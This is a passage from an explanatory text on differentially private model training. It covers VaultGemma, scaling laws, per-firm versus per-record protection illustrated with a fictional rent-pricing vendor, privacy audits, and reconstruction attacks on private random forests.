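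Large batches help because the noise in step 4 doesn't grow with the batch, so more records dilute it. In ordinary training, a developer can use small batches and take more steps for about the same result. To measure how private training differs, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict the best way to allocate a given amount of computing.

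The best model size is much smaller for private training than for ordinary training. With 10²² calculations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. More computing eventually stops helping unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, the gains level off at about 10²⁰ calculations. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take data from about a billion people, even at a generous ε of 10.

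### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model. It was then the largest model with public parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. As Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe in *VaultGemma*, they trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a batch of about 518,000 sequences, spread over 2,048 chips. They chose these settings with a refined version of McKenna and colleagues' method, which predicted the model's final error to within 1 percent.

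VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether a sequence was in the training data can therefore become at most about 88 percent sure. This ε is based on comparing training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place. Under a stricter definition, which compares a sequence with any other sequence, ε would be about 4 and the attacker could become at most about 98 percent sure.

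The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a document or a person. The software cut long documents into several sequences, and it could include the same document up to seven times. Because each copy counts as a separate sequence, the simplest calculation gives an ε of 14 for a passage that appears seven times.

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. It produced no exact or near copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model produced some. This is encouraging but is little evidence about weaker leaks, such as an attacker being able to tell that a passage was in the training data.

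Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma considerably less capable. The table compares its scores with those of a Google model of the same size trained without it, and with those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
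| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The privately trained VaultGemma used an older model design and training recipe than Gemma 3, so privacy doesn't account for all of the performance gap between them.

### Facts that appear too rarely

The trivia scores suggest that private models are worst at specific facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by having models write Wikipedia articles from their titles and using software to check what share of the claims the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 percent and Gemma 3 50.4 percent. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although it predates those articles. The software didn't always agree with human judges, but in a smaller test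 the judges also found more unsupported claims from a privately trained model.

Another experiment shows how often a fact must recur before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained a small GPT-2 model on them in 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

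When the private models hadn't learned something, they made up something else instead of leaving it out. Similarly, a private rent model could not learn the $1,600 premium on Cedar's penthouse from a single lease, so it would return a rent near $1,500, with no sign that the figure was a poor guess.

Private training benefits Cedar but not renters. It tends to remove the penthouse's rent, which appears only once in the vendor's table, but keep the 0.05, because every lease contains some evidence of how tenants respond to an increase.

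### Protecting a firm instead of a lease

A privacy guarantee for each lease does little to protect a large landlord, just as a guarantee for each nurse does little to protect a hospital. If Birch supplies 10,000 leases and the vendor trains at ε = 1 per lease, Birch's own ε is 10,000 by the simplest calculation. The other term, δ, grows even faster. For a landlord with ten leases, ε rises to 10 and δ becomes about 12,800 times larger. Researchers have found tighter formulas for DP-SGD, but the protection still weakens as a landlord supplies more leases.

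*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang et al., 2024) compares two ways to protect everything that one person supplies. The first is to keep only a few records per person and add enough noise to cover them all. The second is to change DP-SGD so that each step picks people at random, averages the changes from each person's records into one, and clips that average. If the vendor did this with landlords, Birch's 10,000 leases could move the model no further than Cedar's two. Like the safety zone's 25 percent cap, this would keep any one landlord from dominating.

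Chua and colleagues tested both methods by adapting a small GPT-2 model to Enron emails, where they protected each sender, and to book summaries, where they protected each book. The median Enron sender had written two emails in the training data, and one had written 5,049. The second method usually did slightly better. The table gives its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

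| Privacy | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| ε = 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| ε = 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |

Protecting senders reduced accuracy a lot, even at ε = 8. The drop on book summaries looks smaller, but there were fewer than 200 books, and the private models may have learned little from them at any ε.

The number of firms matters because averaging over more of them dilutes the noise more. Suppose five landlords supply 10,000 leases each, every lease is used in every training step, and the noise is four times the clipping limit. If the vendor protects individual leases, it divides the noise by 50,000, which makes it negligible. If it protects landlords, it divides the noise by only five, which leaves 0.8 times the clipping limit, while the average change can't be longer than the limit itself.

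Ponomareva and colleagues discuss hospitals that pool patient records and want to protect each hospital as a whole. They estimate that training a language model with differential privacy typically needs at least tens of thousands of protected units, and note that it would be very hard to find that many hospitals or businesses. A formula with only two fitted numbers needs far fewer, and 500 landlords might be enough. The vendor could therefore protect whole firms if it used a simple model, but would struggle to do so with a complex one.

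The vendor also has to know which leases belong to the same firm. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a person with two accounts, whose ε doubles from 1 to 2 when the guarantee covers each account separately. A landlord who holds buildings through 20 subsidiaries would have an ε of 20 if the vendor counted each subsidiary as a firm.

### Checking that the guarantee holds

The privacy guarantee holds only if the training program does what the proof assumes. In Abadi and colleagues' proof, the program picks each record independently for every batch. They noted that in practice, programs shuffle the records once and cut them into batches because this is faster. The two methods don't leak exactly the same amount of information. For VaultGemma, Sinha and colleagues used a sampling method closer to the one in the proof and matched their privacy accounting to it.

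An audit can catch such mistakes by attacking the program and measuring what leaks. Suppose an inspector trains 1,000 small models with an invented lease in the data and 1,000 without it, then runs a membership test on each. If the vendor's claim of ε = 1 is true, then, ignoring δ, the test can flag models trained with the lease at most e (about 2.72) times as often as models trained without it. If it flags 300 of the first group and 20 of the second, it flags the first group 15 times as often, which requires an ε of at least ln 15 (about 2.7). Chance would hardly explain so large a difference, so the program must have a flaw.

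Passing an audit doesn't prove that a model is private, because a better attack might succeed. Some audits train thousands of models, which is practical for a renewal formula but not for a large language model, so researchers often plant secrets in the training data of a single model instead. The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes such a test on GPT-2 models adapted to Yelp reviews. The model trained without differential privacy reproduced the planted secrets 80 percent of the time. The survey concludes that private training protected the secrets effectively, and that the largest private model was almost as useful as the ordinary one.

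Evidence on differentially private training of language models is still limited. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) notes that an earlier audit tested only one value of ε and few ways of adapting a model.

Audits can also measure risks that the formal guarantee doesn't cover. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest checking what leaks about a person who contributed ten records when the guarantee covers only one record. An inspector could similarly test whether a model that protects each lease reveals Birch's average increase.

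### Private random forests

Tree models are closer to what a pricing vendor might use, and an attacker can reconstruct nearly all of an ordinary random forest's training data from the model. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, tested whether differential privacy prevents this. In their forests, the program chooses each tree's questions at random, without using the data, and adds Laplace noise to the number of records in each final branch. All the trees share one privacy budget, so more trees mean more noise in each count.

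The attacker has the forest, including the noisy counts, and knows ε. A solver searches for the set of records most likely to have produced those counts. Gorgé and colleagues trained forests on 100 records at a time, then measured the share of yes-or-no features that the solver got wrong. The table gives results for criminal offenders and trees five questions deep. Random guessing gets 21 percent of the features wrong.

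| Trees | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| 10 | 29% | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| 30 | 32% | 27% | 25% | 7% |

An ε of 0.1 protected the records in nearly every setting, but the forests often predicted no better than a model that always chose the most common outcome. Forests of 5 or 10 trees were the worst compromise at moderate ε, because they gave the solver many counts with little noise in each. At ε = 5, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 with 10 trees and 8.5 with 30.

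Gorgé and colleagues state in their summary that the only fully resistant forests predicted no better than always giving the same answer. Their detailed results include a few exceptions, which were either single trees or forests of 20 to 30 trees. A single tree reveals little, and averaging the predictions of a large forest's trees partly cancels the noise.

These results don't violate the mathematical guarantee. At ε = 5, the guarantee allows an attacker who starts with even odds on a fact to become more than 99 percent sure of it, so a successful attack is not surprising. The results at ε = 1 are harder to interpret, because random guessing is a weak comparison. It ignores which features are common among offenders, and an attacker can learn that from a forest even if the forest exposes no one in particular. Critics of the census experiment made a similar point about guessing people's race.

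The small samples also make differential privacy look more harmful to accuracy than it would be with more data. With 100 records, a final branch of a five-question tree holds about three of them, so noise of 2.8 is nearly as large as the count. With 10,000 leases, the branch would hold about 300, and the same noise would hardly matter, while each lease would have the same formal protection.

### Disputes over private training

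Ponomareva and colleagues call values of ε below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong. But at ε = 10, an attacker who starts with even odds could in theory become 99.995 percent sure that a record was in the data. Defenders of such values reply that this limit assumes an attacker who knows every other record, which few real attackers do, and that recovering a record's contents is harder than detecting its presence. If Cedar's rent could be any of 1,024 amounts, an attacker with no other information could become at most 13 percent sure of the right one at ε = 5.

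McKenna and colleagues note that an ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful protection against membership tests, but that researchers have found that even larger values protect against reconstruction. The forests show that this protection doesn't extend to every kind of model. Relying on a large ε also means assuming that no attack will do better than those researchers have tried so far, and differential privacy was meant to make that assumption unnecessary.

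Developers often get better accuracy by training a model on web text without differential privacy, then using differential privacy when they adapt it to sensitive data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) question whether the resulting model should be called private. It can memorize personal details from web pages during the first stage, and a misleading label could reduce public trust in differential privacy. They add that the usual tests may overstate how well this approach works, since sensitive fields such as medicine may be poorly represented on the web. The best models are also too large to run on people's own devices, so users must send their data to a company.

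Training VaultGemma with differential privacy throughout addresses the first objection, but it makes the model less capable, as shown above. A pricing vendor could more easily start from advertised rents, which landlords publish deliberately.

**Secrets that span many records.** Brown and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that private information in text has no clear boundaries, so protecting one record at a time can miss it. For example, a whole family may mention an illness in their messages. *It's My Data Too* (2025) uses the example of a secret that appears in several emails. It proposes linking each email to everyone involved and protecting all of a person's emails together. Business data have the same problem. If monthly rent lists repeat a one-year lease 12 times, a guarantee of ε = 1 per row weakens to ε = 12 for the lease.

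Ponomareva and colleagues reply that the protection weakens gradually as a fact appears in more people's data. If it appears in five people's data, ε is five times as large, so a small ε still leaves some protection. That helps a family whose illness comes up in a few messages, but not a firm whose usual discount appears in thousands of invoices.

Private training, like private statistics, is supposed to preserve facts about the whole group. Chua and colleagues describe its purpose as learning the general properties of a data set while ignoring what is sensitive in individual records. Even with firm-level protection, landlords could still use a model to estimate how many tenants will accept an 8 percent increase. A vendor might even argue that such protection makes an age threshold unnecessary. It could then train on last week's leases, and Ash would learn how tenants are responding now instead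 of a year ago.
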